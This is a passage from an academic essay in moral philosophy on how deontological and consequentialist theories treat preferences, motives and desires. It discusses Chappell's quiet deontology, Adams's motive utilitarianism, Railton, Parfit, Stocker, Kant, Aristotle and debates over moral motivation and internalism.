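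A version of the argument that does not rely on sizes also works against her. It adds one unrelated murder, committed by a stranger in another town, to some of the outcomes.

1. Five Killings plus the unrelated murder is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five plus the unrelated murder, since the same addition to both should not change their order.
2. One Killing to Prevent Five plus the unrelated murder is preferable to Failed Prevention, since two people die instead of six.
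3. Failed Prevention is at least as preferable as Six Killings.
4. Six Killings is as good as Five Killings plus the unrelated murder, since both contain six ordinary murders.

If preferability is transitive, Five Killings plus the unrelated murder is preferable to itself. The robust deontologist must therefore say either that a murder in another town can change how she should rank what Protagonist does, or that her preferences do not form a single order.

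I think the second option is better for her. She can say that her view determines what we should want whenever somebody has a choice to make. Before Protagonist acts, we should want him to do nothing. Once he has killed, we should want the rescue to work. She would say that these preferences depend on the choice being made and don't come from one ranking of possible worlds, just as some moral theories make the permissibility of an act depend on which other acts are available. This has a considerable drawback, because she can't say how an observer who learns of all four outcomes at once should rank them. Her view would still prescribe preferences to everybody, but it would no longer prescribe a preference order.

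### The case for quiet deontology

A quiet deontologist rejects premise 2, and the rest of the argument then causes her no trouble. This would be a poor reason to adopt the view if it had no other support, but it has some. The strongest case for it, I think, goes like this:

1. Each person has a claim not to have others kill them as a means, and constraints rest on this claim.
2. A bystander who hopes that Protagonist will kill the sixth person does not kill anyone or help to.
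3. So her hope does not violate the sixth person's claim.
4. She should care equally about all six people.
5. Five of them die in one outcome and only one in the other.
6. So, unless something else counts against it, she should prefer One Killing to Prevent Five.

A variant that a referee suggested to Chappell makes the conclusion more intuitive. In it, you see a newspaper headline about someone who had to choose between killing one person and letting five die. Before reading on, many people would hope that one person died rather than five, even if they think the killing would have been wrong. The choice is already over, so this hope doesn't feel like encouraging the killing. But the headline may also make people think more about the deaths than about how they happened, so anyone who finds this variant decisive has reason to ask whether they would feel the same about the surgeon on the security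 camera.

Robust deontologists will object to the step from 2 to 3. If someone hopes that a murderer will use me to save five others, I might reasonably feel that she fails to respect me, even though she never touches me. But the five could complain too if she hoped that nobody would save them. Since someone could complain whichever outcome she hoped for, we can't tell from the complaint alone which hope is disrespectful.

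A deontologist who is quiet only towards bystanders can also explain why Protagonist should not share the bystanders' preference. Suppose Protagonist counts each of his own killings as −6 and each of other people's as −1. He ranks Five Killings at −5, One Killing to Prevent Five at −6, and both Failed Prevention and Six Killings at −11. He therefore prefers not to kill, but if he has killed, he cares as much as he should about whether the five survive. Chappell's contradiction does not arise for him because the murder that Six Killings adds to Five Killings is his own, which he counts as worse than an ordinary murder.

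Andrew Forcehimes and Luke Semrau argue that agent-relative consequentialism is implausible because it can forbid an act yet imply that it would be preferable if everyone did it. Suppose Nadia and Omar can each kill one person to prevent four separate murders by strangers. Each counts a killing they commit as −5 and a killing by anyone else as −1.

| | Omar refrains | Omar kills |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia refrains | Nadia −8, Omar −8 | Nadia −5, Omar −9 |
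| Nadia kills | Nadia −9, Omar −5 | Nadia −6, Omar −6 |

Nadia and Omar each prefer to refrain from killing, whatever the other does. Yet both prefer the outcome in which both kill to the one in which both refrain. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, except that neither of them is selfish.

Hammerton (2020), in *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat*, replies that this is closely related to a problem Derek Parfit raised about common-sense morality, and that Parfit's solution can be adapted to it. Parfit proposed, roughly, that when everyone would achieve their aims better if they all departed from a theory, the theory should require them to do so. This proposal is attractive for duties to one's own children, which were among Parfit's examples. But if it applied without restriction, it would require Nadia and Omar each to kill an innocent person, and few deontologists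 will want that. They might do better to accept that people who rightly refuse to kill can all regret the result.

### The charge that quiet constraints don't matter

Chappell objects to quiet deontology mainly because it makes constraints unimportant. If the outcome in which Protagonist kills is preferable, we ought to care about it more, and the rule against killing looks like a hang-up he would do well to ignore. A deontologist may insist that he has an "obligation" to refrain, but Chappell thinks that if nobody should want him to fulfil it, the claim should trouble a utilitarian no more than a disagreement about what is "honourable" among people who see no reason to care about honour.

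He adds the example of a demon who will torture humanity unless we take a pill that makes us vicious. Being vicious is not fitting, but obviously we should take the pill. So when what is fitting conflicts with what is preferable, we should bring about what is preferable.

The example supports less than Chappell needs. Taking a pill violates nobody's rights, so a deontologist can agree that we should take it. The example shows that we may give up having the right attitudes to prevent a disaster, but it does not show that we may kill an innocent person to prevent one, which is what a quiet deontologist denies.

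She can also reply that a constraint forbidding Protagonist to save five lives is important in any ordinary sense, because it determines what he must do in a matter of life and death. Calling it unimportant because bystanders should not want him to obey it assumes that whatever matters for how he should act must also matter for what they should hope. A commenter on Chappell's post defended separating action from hope on Kantian grounds, arguing that our preference for fewer deaths comes from a natural love of others, while for something to matter morally is just for it to be obligatory.

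Ordinary duties sometimes require people to work toward outcomes they don't want. A barrister must defend her client as well as she can, even if she privately hopes that the jury will convict him. Her hope doesn't make the duty unimportant or mean that she is confused. But the comparison gives quiet deontology only limited support. We want barristers to do their duty because trials would be less fair if they didn't. A quiet constraint has no such purpose, since bystanders should regret that Protagonist obeys it, even after taking every effect of his obedience into account.

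The complaint is strongest against people who are quiet towards everyone. As Chappell reports, Howard Nye, David Plunkett and John Ku hold that it may be wrong to kill one person to save five even though we should prefer and hope to do it. They think it would be "monstrously narcissistic" to look fondly on following the dictates of reason instead of on saving more lives. On their view, Protagonist should not kill the one person but should hope that he will. If he did, he would act wrongly, although he was right to want it. This is consistent, but it is hard to imagine deliberating this way, because people normally decide what to do partly by deciding which available future is best. Someone who is quiet only towards bystanders doesn't have this difficulty.

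Chappell also answers Howard's argument that constraints don't come from reasons for preferring outcomes. He says reasons for acting and reasons for preferring could still match. Perhaps Protagonist should prefer not to kill *because* he has decisive reason not to. This reverses Portmore's order of explanation, in which the preference comes first. Robust deontologists can use this possibility, but it gives a quiet deontologist no reason to give up her view about bystanders.

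Most of the philosophers who have responded to Chappell seem willing to accept quiet deontology. In a later post, *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, he reports that almost every deontologist who commented on his paper, including every critical referee, ended up endorsing the view. He names two exceptions, Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon. One journal rejected the paper as "uninteresting" on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists were obviously quiet. People who write and referee papers on constraints are a small and unusual group, and Chappell is reporting on his own critics, so this is weak evidence about deontologists in general and even weaker evidence about people who have never read any moral philosophy.

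### Stopping other people

The difference between robust and quiet deontology matters most when a bystander can interfere. Suppose you can stop Protagonist by locking a door, without sacrificing anything. You have some reason to lock it if you ought to prefer that he not kill, but if you ought to prefer that he kill, you have no such reason and a strong reason to leave it unlocked.

A reason to prevent a wrong is also different from a reason to prevent the harm it does. Almost everyone thinks you should stop a man from committing murder for fun if you easily can. A quiet deontologist agrees, because the victim would otherwise die. To tell her apart from a robust deontologist, we need cases in which stopping a wrong makes the outcome worse.

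Chappell illustrates this with a vote. A trolley will kill five people unless a robot pushes a man in front of it, and the robot does whatever a majority of the onlookers vote for. One onlooker is a utilitarian and the others are quiet deontologists. The deontologists won't vote to push, because that might make them complicit. But they want the robot to push, and they have no duty to vote, so Chappell concludes that they should abstain and leave the decision to the utilitarian.

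Chappell thinks the same reasoning applies to public debate. In his view, quiet deontologists who agree that policies such as kidney markets would have better results should not campaign against them as wrong, or sit on ethics councils and advise governments against them. A reader replied that quiet deontologists can consistently discourage consequentialist thinking, because violating rights rarely leads to better results in practice and people are bad at recognizing the cases where it does. Chappell accepted that this could be a sound reason in some settings, but doubted that it extends to high-stakes public policy.

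The conclusion about policy depends on more than quiet deontology. As Chappell says in a footnote, his argument rules out only a concern with other people's wrongdoing as such, and leaves open which outcomes are better. Someone might still oppose kidney markets because of their results if they think the markets would harm poor donors, or if they count every violation of rights as a bad thing to minimize.

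Interfering is also an act, and constraints may apply to it. If Protagonist has already started a rescue, locking the door might amount to killing the five, and then even a robust deontologist could think it wrong. Now suppose the sixth person is fighting Protagonist off and calls to you for help. On the quiet view, you should hope that she loses. I find this the hardest consequence of the view to accept, although a quiet deontologist may say that your duty to help her doesn't depend on what you hope.

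### What a ban prescribes

A theory that consists only of bans on acts leaves open whether it is robust or quiet. Its defender might decline to answer, saying that the theory is only about obligations. Chappell replies that there are still facts about what people ought to prefer, and a set of obligations can't be correct unless it fits with some plausible account of those facts. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it doesn't make the answer part of the original theory. To get from "Protagonist must not kill" to "we should prefer that he not kill", we need a further principle, such as Setiya's nexus for Protagonist himself or the stronger form of Chappell's second premise for everyone else.

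If the theory includes such principles, it prescribes preferences even to people who will never face the choice. A robust deontologist who reads about Protagonist and hopes he killed has a preference that violates her own theory, though she has done nothing wrong.

If the theory is quiet towards everyone, its bans give nobody a reason to prefer that the banned acts not be done. Someone who accepts it may well prefer that murders not happen, but her reason is that she cares about the victims, and she would have that reason even if murder broke no rule. If the theory is quiet only towards bystanders, the ban prescribes a preference to Protagonist and to nobody else. So if we know only that a person thinks it wrong to kill one to prevent five killings, we don't know what her theory implies she should hope for when the choice is someone else's.

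## What moral theories say about motives and desires

A theory that only bans acts need not set standards for people's desires. Many moral theories also count some desires as better to have than others, or require people to care about particular things. The desires a theory favours don't always lead to the acts it favours.

### Criteria, decision procedures and motives

A criterion of rightness differs from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Driver's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that we can easily turn a consequentialist criterion into a procedure by telling people to try, on each occasion, to do whatever would produce the most good. In ordinary circumstances this is probably a poor procedure, even by the criterion's own standard.

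Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, gives the example of a timid employee who deserves a raise but knows he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about whether to ask for it. If asking is the best thing to do, he is more likely to do it without first considering whether it is best.

Some consequentialists tie the criterion of rightness to the decision procedure. "Subjective consequentialism" is Railton's name for the view that people should always try to work out which available act would do the most good. He defends "objective consequentialism", the view that an act is right if it would in fact do the most good, however the agent came to choose it.

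A motive is different from both a criterion and a procedure. Two nurses may follow the same checklist and meet the same standard of care, one because she is fond of her patients and the other because she wants a promotion. W. D. Ross, who thought there were several basic duties, such as keeping promises, argued that duty concerns only the act, because people can have a duty to do only what they can choose to do. A man can choose to repay a loan this afternoon, but he can't choose to be moved by gratitude, so his duty is only to repay the loan. Ross still thought that some motives were morally better than others.

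### Adams's visitor to Chartres

Adams (1976) asks in *Motive Utilitarianism* what a person who was morally perfect by utilitarian standards would want. He rejects the obvious answer, that she would want above all to maximize utility (for a classic utilitarian, total happiness), because having this as one's controlling desire does not generally make for human happiness. He then considers motive utilitarianism, on which a pattern of motivation is morally better the more utility there is in having it. By "motives" he means mainly wants and desires, so the theory ranks preferences in the desire sense.

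In his example, an art lover called Jack plans to spend a morning on his first visit to Chartres cathedral but stays all day because he wants to see everything. He will miss dinner, drive for hours at night, which he hates, and have trouble finding somewhere to sleep, but overall he will think the day well spent. He is now looking at some carvings on the choir screen that he doesn't much enjoy and won't remember well. He knows he would be happier on balance if he skipped them, but he brushes this aside. By act-utilitarian standards he is acting wrongly. Yet if he had cared more about utility than about seeing everything, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral much less.

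Some invented numbers show how both his motive and his act can be assessed by utility with different results.

| Jack's stronger interest | Happiness from the visit | Loss from staying too long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing everything | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Maximizing utility | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Motive utilitarianism compares the two rows and favours an interest in seeing everything. Act utilitarianism compares the acts open to Jack, given that he already has that interest. If he left on time, he would get 100 instead of 80. Leaving is an available act because he could leave if he wanted to, but someone with his enthusiasm won't want to. His extra happiness comes from the enthusiasm, not from the time he spends at the choir screen, so it does not justify staying there. Leaving is therefore the act with the most utility, even though the desire with the most utility will make him stay.

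A critic might say that Jack should be just as interested in the cathedral but even more interested in utility. Adams answers that "a great concern to squeeze out the last drop of utility" tends to get in the way of enjoyment. Replacing this concern with many particular desires, each exactly as strong as its object is useful, would not help, because a desire to leave early that was strong enough to get Jack out on time would probably spoil his visit just as much. This psychological claim may not be true of everyone. For example, it would not apply to someone who lost his enthusiasm for the cathedral as soon as his alarm rang.

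An act utilitarian might also try to absorb Adams's theory by pointing out that acquiring useful motives can itself be useful. Adams replies that his theory is about the motives people ought to have, not the ones they ought to try to have. In his example, Martha is a scrupulous utilitarian who has acted rightly, by act-utilitarian standards, as often as she could. She has often tried to become strongly interested in particular things, because this would make her and her acquaintances happier, but she has always failed. Mary has always had such interests without trying. Act utilitarianism gives us no grounds for criticizing Martha, but motive utilitarianism gives us a reason to say that she has lived less well than Mary. This is compatible with Ross's argument, because a person can lack the best desires without having failed in any duty.

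Adams does see a problem with holding both kinds of utilitarianism. If it is often better not even to try to do what act utilitarianism requires, its requirements are hard to take seriously as moral obligations. He prefers "conscience utilitarianism", which limits duty to the acts that the most useful kind of conscience would demand. On this view, Jack does nothing wrong at the choir screen, but shoplifting and trivial lies are still wrong. Adams also doubts that applying the test of utility separately to acts, motives and conscience produces anything that counts as a morality. The blog post *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020) discusses this doubt and asks how right motives would have to be related to right acts.

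Adams is also not convinced that utility is all that makes a motive good. An industrialist's greed may sometimes do more good than kindness would, even predictably, but we still want to call it a worse motive. We could instead judge each type of motive by its average effects, but these depend on how we describe the motive. A woman's desire to protect her husband might also be a desire to protect the head of her government, and a desire to protect a man who has betrayed the public's trust. These types of desire surely have very different average effects.

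### Wrong acts from motives worth keeping

Railton also thinks people should often have non-utilitarian motives, but he rejects conscience utilitarianism. Even the most useful conscience may sometimes require an act that doesn't have the best results, and Railton thinks such an act is wrong.

Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. She can care about her friends for their own sake. Her motives should meet what Railton calls a counterfactual condition. She need not act for the sake of doing right, but she would try to live differently if she thought her way of life was morally indefensible. Railton compares this to a competitive tennis player who learns that he will win more if he thinks less about winning. The player becomes absorbed in the game and comes to enjoy it for its own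 sake, but he would have gone back to his old approach if the change had made him play worse.

Juan, Railton's main example, has a commuting marriage and normally sees his wife Linda every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He knows that sending the fare to OXFAM would do more good, even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt, and he could do so if he tried. Railton concludes that the trip is wrong. But if Juan had a character that would lead him to send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda, and he might become cynical and self-centred and do less good in the end. So perhaps he should have a character that sometimes leads him to do wrong knowingly.

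Parfit describes a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Clare can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. Because she loves her child, she benefits him instead of the stranger. According to consequentialism, this is wrong. But if things would go worse overall if she loved her child less, consequentialism also implies that it would be wrong for her to make herself lose this love. Parfit thinks she can say that she acted wrongly, but from motives she ought to keep, and he calls this "blameless wrongdoing". The excuse is easier to accept if the stranger misses a holiday than if he dies. It also depends on the effects of Clare's love over her whole life, which she could hardly check.

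Consequentialism is consistent about Clare because its two rankings apply to different choices. If she is choosing whom to benefit, the stranger ranks above her child. If she is choosing whether to change her motives, she has to compare whole lives, and the best is the one in which she loves her child, even though it includes some wrong acts.

Parfit calls a theory *indirectly* self-defeating if people achieve the aims it gives them less well when they try to achieve them. Consequentialism might be indirectly self-defeating if everyone were what he calls a "pure do-gooder", who always tries to make outcomes as good as possible, since much of people's happiness comes from acting on love and other strong desires. Parfit doesn't think this counts against consequentialism, because it would then require people to have other motives. A theory is *directly* self-defeating if people achieve its aims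 less well even when they succeed in following it. Nadia and Omar's agent-relative theory is like this, because both refuse to kill and both prefer the outcome in which they would have killed.

In Parfit's terms, a theory is self-effacing if it requires people to make themselves believe some other theory. Self-effacement goes further than requiring other motives, since Clare can love her child and still be a consequentialist. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people don't follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to convert to Kantianism, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton thinks this would show that people should not accept consequentialism, not that it is false. Some philosophers reply that people must be able to teach a true moral theory publicly without violating it. Railton considers this requirement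 question-begging, because it exempts teaching a theory from assessment by its consequences.

### Stocker's hospital visit

Juan and Clare's motives differ from what makes acts right on their theory. Michael Stocker objects to this kind of separation in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976). He thinks that in a good life, people's motives match their values.

In Michael Stocker's best-known example, you are in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits you again. You thank him warmly for coming all the way across town, and he says that he always tries to do what he thinks is his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but it becomes clear that he means it literally. He came because he thought it was his duty, or perhaps because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more or would be easier to cheer up, and not because you are friends.

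Stocker's argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Love and friendship are among the greatest goods.
2. Loving someone requires caring about that person for their own sake.
3. A person moved only by pleasure, duty or the general good does not care about anyone in this way, because anybody else who served the purpose equally well would do.
4. So people who take their motives directly from a theory of pleasure, duty or the general good cannot have love or friendship.
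5. If they have other motives, their motives are divided from their reasons.
6. So they must either miss some of the greatest goods or live a divided life.

Stocker applies the argument to egoists and deontologists as well as utilitarians. He doesn't think that harmony between motives and reasons is always for the best. It would have been much better if the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann had not been motivated to do what he thought he should.

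Railton can accept the first four steps, but he denies that the division in step 5 has to be harmful. He contrasts Juan with John, another apparently model husband. John explains his devotion to his wife Anne by saying that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs best, which might well hurt her. Juan at first says only that he loves Linda. After a friend presses him about needier people, he adds that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. Railton argues that Juan can care about Linda for her own sake even if his commitment to her is conditional. If he couldn't, the argument goes, nobody could care about both a spouse and a child for their own sakes, since at most one of these commitments can prevail when they conflict.

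Stocker anticipates the suggestion that a theory might recommend an indirect strategy. He replies that such a theory would need a further theory about which motives go with which acts. He adds that people who believe their love needs some justification beyond itself can go on loving only through something like self-deception. The demand for a further theory is reasonable, but the claim about self-deception seems too strong, because a woman who knows that playing football is good for her heart can still play for fun.

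Cocking and Oakley (1995) raise a more difficult objection in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*. They argue that changing a consequentialist's motives isn't enough, because the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Suppose Juan would leave Linda if he thought that leaving would do slightly more good. Railton would reply that most commitments are conditional and people can still hold them firmly. That is true, but the kind of condition matters. Ending a friendship because the friend betrayed you is a response to that friend, while ending it because you could do more good elsewhere is not. Railton admits that nobody can be expected to meet the counterfactual condition strictly. But if Juan would hardly ever leave Linda, he is a better husband and further from meeting the condition.

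Utilitarians can also reply that direct concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian motive. *The Alienation Objection*, a page on utilitarianism.net, calls this the subsumption strategy. A utilitarian can care about each person for that person's own sake, rather than wanting a large total of happiness as such. If Smith were like this, he could visit you for your sake, after noticing that you needed company more than anyone else he knew. You could no longer complain that he didn't care about you, but you might still mind that he would care just as much about any other equally lonely patient.

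### Kant's test of maxims

Kantians can say that Smith need not visit the hospital from a sense of duty. Barbara Herman has argued that a sense of duty can act as a limit on what a person does from other motives. Smith could visit because he likes you, but be ready to stay away if visiting would mean doing something wrong. To show why affection needs a limit, Herman describes a person struggling with a heavy load late at night at the back door of an art museum. A kind passer-by immediately wants to help, but the person may be a thief.

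In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tests a maxim by asking whether a person could will that it become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and when fully stated it includes what she will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. Maxims usually start from inclination, since people want something and form a plan to get it. One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money and thinks of borrowing it on a promise that he knows he can't keep.

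1. The man states his maxim, which is to borrow money when he needs it and promise to repay it, though he knows he never will.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone acts on this maxim.
3. He asks whether the maxim could work in that world. It could not, because nobody would believe such promises.
4. If it had passed, he would also have to ask whether he could rationally will that there be such a world.

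Kant applies step 4 to a prosperous man whose maxim is never to help anyone. A world in which nobody helped others could exist, but Kant argues that the man can't rationally will it, because he will sometimes need help himself.

The test forbids the borrower to get money by a false promise, but it doesn't forbid him to want money. If he borrows money and repays it just so that people will lend to him again, he does nothing wrong, though Kant would say his act has no moral worth. This suggests that the test is only a filter, which rejects some of the plans that arise from inclination and adds no purposes of its own. Some of what Kant says supports this reading. He calls humanity, as an end in itself, a limiting condition on everyone's freedom of action, and he says we should think of this end negatively, as something we must never act against. Hegel complained that the test has no content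 of its own, and that it rules out theft only if we already assume there should be property.

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), however, Kant claims that everyone has a duty to adopt two ends, their own perfection and the happiness of others. One can use his test to argue for the second.

1. It is wrong to have a maxim of never helping anyone.
2. So everyone must be willing to help other people sometimes.
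3. Someone who helps only when it serves his other purposes is still indifferent to other people.
4. It is wrong to be indifferent to other people in this way.
5. So everyone must adopt the happiness of others as an end in its own right.

The difficulty is in premise 4. A businessman who gives to charity for the publicity doesn't have a maxim of *never* helping, so the argument against that maxim does not apply to him. Kant gets further with another principle, that we should always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. He argues in the *Groundwork* that fully treating others as ends requires us not only to avoid harming them but also to try to further their ends as far as we can. Probably the test of maxims mainly filters them, while Kant's theory as a whole also supplies ends. The same dispute can arise over Korsgaard's reflective endorsement, which descends from the test.

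Kant thought we have a duty to make other people's happiness one of our ends, but not a duty to feel love for them, because nobody can feel love at will. Having this end affects a person's choices and overall ranking, but it doesn't completely determine either, since Kant leaves people some latitude about whom to help and how much. He also thought we have an indirect duty to cultivate our sympathy, for instance by not avoiding places where we will find poor or sick people. He expected that people who do good to others would often come to love them, so Smith's visits might eventually make him fond of you.

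### Aristotle on virtue and continence

Aristotle asks more of people's desires than Kant does. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes people who want the right things from people who do what is right against a contrary desire. For example, when a host offers more wine to two guests who have had enough, one may not want it, while the other wants it but declines.

- The *temperate* guest doesn't want more and declines without regret.
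- The *continent* guest wants more, but he judges that he shouldn't have it and declines.
- The *incontinent* guest also judges that he shouldn't have it, but he drinks it anyway.
- The *self-indulgent* guest drinks it and thinks it right to take whatever pleasure is on offer.

The temperate guest and the continent guest do the same thing, so a theory that assesses only acts would not distinguish them. Aristotle ranks the temperate guest higher because his desires agree with his judgement. He says nobody would call a man just if he didn't enjoy acting justly. Kant describes virtue as a kind of strength in resisting inclinations, which sounds more like Aristotle's continence, though he also thinks people should do their duty cheerfully.

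A contrary desire doesn't always show that something is wrong with a person. Aristotle says that facing death is painful for a brave man, and more painful the better his life is, because he has more to lose. Philippa Foot suggested separating such cases from mere continence by asking whether an act is difficult because of the person's circumstances or because of her character. A starving man finds it harder than a rich man to return a lost purse, but he may be just as honest. A rich man who has to struggle with himself to return it is not very honest. The woman who dreads visiting her uncle could be either kind of case. If he insults her every Sunday, her dread is no defect, but if he is only dull, a kinder person might mind the visits less.

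Aristotle's theory seems to require certain desires, which he thinks people acquire through habit. They become just by doing just acts, ideally from childhood, and gradually come to enjoy doing them. This is compatible with Ross's point that we can't choose our motives on the spot, which leaves open what we can come to want over many years. But a man with a bad upbringing may never learn to enjoy acting justly. Aristotle's theory would then count him as a worse person for lacking desires he can no longer acquire, much as motive utilitarianism does with Martha.

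Modern virtue ethics can demand less for right action than for virtue. If the right act is the one a virtuous person would characteristically perform, the continent guest, who wants the wine but declines it, acts rightly. Driver notes that some neo-Aristotelians think a truly virtuous person must also understand what justifies her acts, though Rosalind Hursthouse doesn't require this for right action.

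Virtue ethics doesn't entirely escape Stocker's objection either. Simon Keller has argued that it is self-effacing too. If Smith told you that he had come because it was what a generous person would do, you would hardly be more pleased than when he said it was his duty. A virtue ethicist who answers that generous people think about their friends and not about generosity is, like Railton, separating what makes an act right from what moves the person who does it.

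### How the theories treat preferences

A moral theory can permit a preference without prescribing it. It tests preferences if it accepts or rejects the ones agents already have, and ranks them if it counts some as better than others. A theory can treat choices in one of these ways and desires in another.

| Theory | Choices | Desires, ends and overall rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Prescribes the act with the most utility | Permits any desire, but prescribes trying to change one's desires when that is the most useful act |
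| Adams's motive utilitarianism | Permits any choice, since it assesses only motives | Ranks desires by the utility of having them |
| Railton's sophisticated consequentialism | Prescribes the act that would do the most good | Ranks desires by their results over a whole life |
| Portmore's consequentialism | Prescribes an act with a prospect at least as preferable as any other | Prescribes an overall ranking of prospects |
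| Ross's theory of duty | Prescribes the act that best fits the agent's duties | Permits any desire as far as duty is concerned, but ranks some motives as morally better |
| Bans on acts alone | Tests choices and rejects the banned ones | Permits any desire, unless a further principle links the bans to preferences |
| Kant's theory | Tests the maxims on which people choose | Permits most inclinations, and prescribes others' happiness and one's own perfection as ends |
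| Aristotle's theory | Prescribes what a virtuous person would choose | Prescribes wanting the right things, and ranks virtue above continence |

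## Whether accepting a moral theory changes what one wants

According to Aristotle's theory, people should want the right things, but a dinner guest can accept the theory and still want more wine than he should have. Whether accepting it gives him any new desire depends on what a moral judgement is and on what motivates people to act.

### Three claims that conflict

Many philosophers find each of the following claims attractive.

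1. Moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act right has some motivation to do it.
3. Beliefs alone neither motivate people nor give rise to anything that does.

Cognitivism holds that moral judgements are beliefs, motivational internalism holds that they always bring motivation, and the Humean theory of motivation holds that beliefs alone never do. If the last two views are true, it seems that moral judgements can't be beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) takes this argument from Russ Shafer-Landau and classifies theories by which of the three claims they reject.

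The usual argument for the third claim is that beliefs should change to fit the facts, while desires need not. If a woman believes there is milk in the fridge and finds none, she should give up the belief, but if she wants there to be milk, nothing is wrong with the desire, and she may go and buy some. It is hard to see how one state of mind could be both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little replies that it could if the belief and the desire are about different propositions. A virtuous person might be in a single state that is both a belief that suffering ought to be relieved and a desire that it be relieved.

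*Expressivists* reject the first claim. They think that to judge an act wrong is, roughly, to be against it, which explains why the judgement comes with motivation. On Dreier's proposal about egoism, for instance, to accept the theory is to have a preference. If expressivists are right, nobody can accept a moral theory without wanting something, but the desire may be weak. The idle worker would have some desire to work and a stronger desire for the forum.

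Internalist cognitivists usually reject the third claim. Some think that a moral belief moves people directly, and others that it produces a desire that does. On either view, accepting a theory can give someone a desire that has no basis in anything she wanted before. Humeans object that two people may both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, yet one writes a cheque and the other feels no inclination to. Their opponents answer that the two must differ in some other belief, or that the second person has a competing motive that hides the moral one. They also point out that people who resist a temptation say they did so because giving in would have been wrong, without mentioning any desire. This is weak evidence, since not every desire is a warm feeling. A juror who dislikes the defendant but votes to acquit him may be acting on a desire to follow the evidence, though she takes no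 pleasure in doing so.

*Externalists* reject the second claim. Most of them think that the effect of a moral theory on a person's desires depends on what she wanted before she accepted it. Similarly, reading that the Leeds train leaves at nine makes me want to be at the station by nine only if I already want to go to Leeds.

Shafer-Landau himself rejects the second and third claims. He thinks moral beliefs can motivate people without depending on a desire, but that exhaustion, depression or a very strong contrary impulse can prevent this.

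The three claims could all be true. Jon Tresan suggests that a belief may count as a moral belief only if some motivation accompanies it, wherever that motivation comes from. Similarly, a man counts as a landlord only if he has a tenant, but this doesn't imply that landlords create tenants. Internalism of this kind would not show anything about how accepting a theory affects a person. If the idle worker lost all inclination to work, he might still believe exactly what he believed before, and we would only have to stop calling it a moral belief.

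All of these positions allow a person's other desires to outweigh moral motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the stronger view, which J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, that knowledge of the good would overrule every contrary inclination. So even if internalism is true, it guarantees a moral desire but doesn't determine what the person will choose or rank highest overall.

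### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Michael Smith argues for internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her that abortion is permissible. We would expect Jones to lose her inclination to protest, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Smith thinks externalists can't explain this acceptably.

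1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgement, her motivation reliably changes to match.
2. If motivation does not come from the judgement itself, it must come from something else about her that persists while her judgement changes.
3. The only thing that could play this role is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.
4. So, according to externalism, a good person wants to be fair or to help her friends only because she thinks these things are right.
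5. But a good person cares about fairness and about her friends for their own sake.
6. So externalism is false.

Philosophers call the desire in the third step a desire to do what is right *de dicto*, because its object is whatever fits the description "right". Someone who wants to do what is right *de re* wants to do things that are in fact right, such as visiting a lonely neighbour, and need not think of them as right. Smith calls caring only about rightness *de dicto* "a fetish or moral vice". Stocker makes a similar complaint about the hospital visitor who came out of duty.

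Smith's explanation of such changes keeps all three conflicting claims in a qualified form. He thinks that to judge an act right is, roughly, to believe that if we were fully rational, we would want ourselves to want to do it. A person who believes this but doesn't want to do the act fails by a standard of rationality she accepts. Insofar as she is rational, she will acquire a desire to do that particular act. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects this account, partly because he denies that what we have reason to do is what we would want to do if we were fully rational.

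Copp also questions the third step of the argument against externalism. A good person might be disposed to form a new desire for whatever she comes to believe is right. The disposition would persist when she changed her mind, but it wouldn't be a further desire from which the others derive. This seems a fair reply, although it doesn't explain why good people have the disposition, which an internalist will want to know.

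In *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999), Sigrún Svavarsdóttir accepts something close to the picture that Smith finds objectionable. She thinks good people have a desire to be moral, which helps them get from judging an act right to wanting to do it. But she denies that this desire must be their only moral concern or the source of all the others, as Wallace (2001) explains in a commentary on her paper. A desire that begins this way can also become independent of the desire to be moral. Someone who gives up meat because she thinks eating it is wrong may have no particular feeling for pigs at first, but a year later she may care what happens to them even when she isn't thinking about morality.

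In *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997), Hallvard Lillehammer argues that concern for what is right *de dicto* is not a fetish, and that it is not always better to care about what is right *de re*. Some ordinary cases support his view. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have no sympathy left for a rude patient, and it is to her credit if she looks after him properly because she thinks she should.

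People who don't yet know what is right are an even better example. A woman who can't decide whether to move her father into a nursing home may lie awake wanting to do the right thing by him. She can't want the right option *de re*, that is, be drawn to that option in particular, because she doesn't know which it is. Nobody would call her desire a fetish, and it explains why her motivation will follow her judgement once she has made it. The charge of fetishism would be fair against someone whose only moral concern was to do the right thing, but externalists don't have to say that good people are like that.

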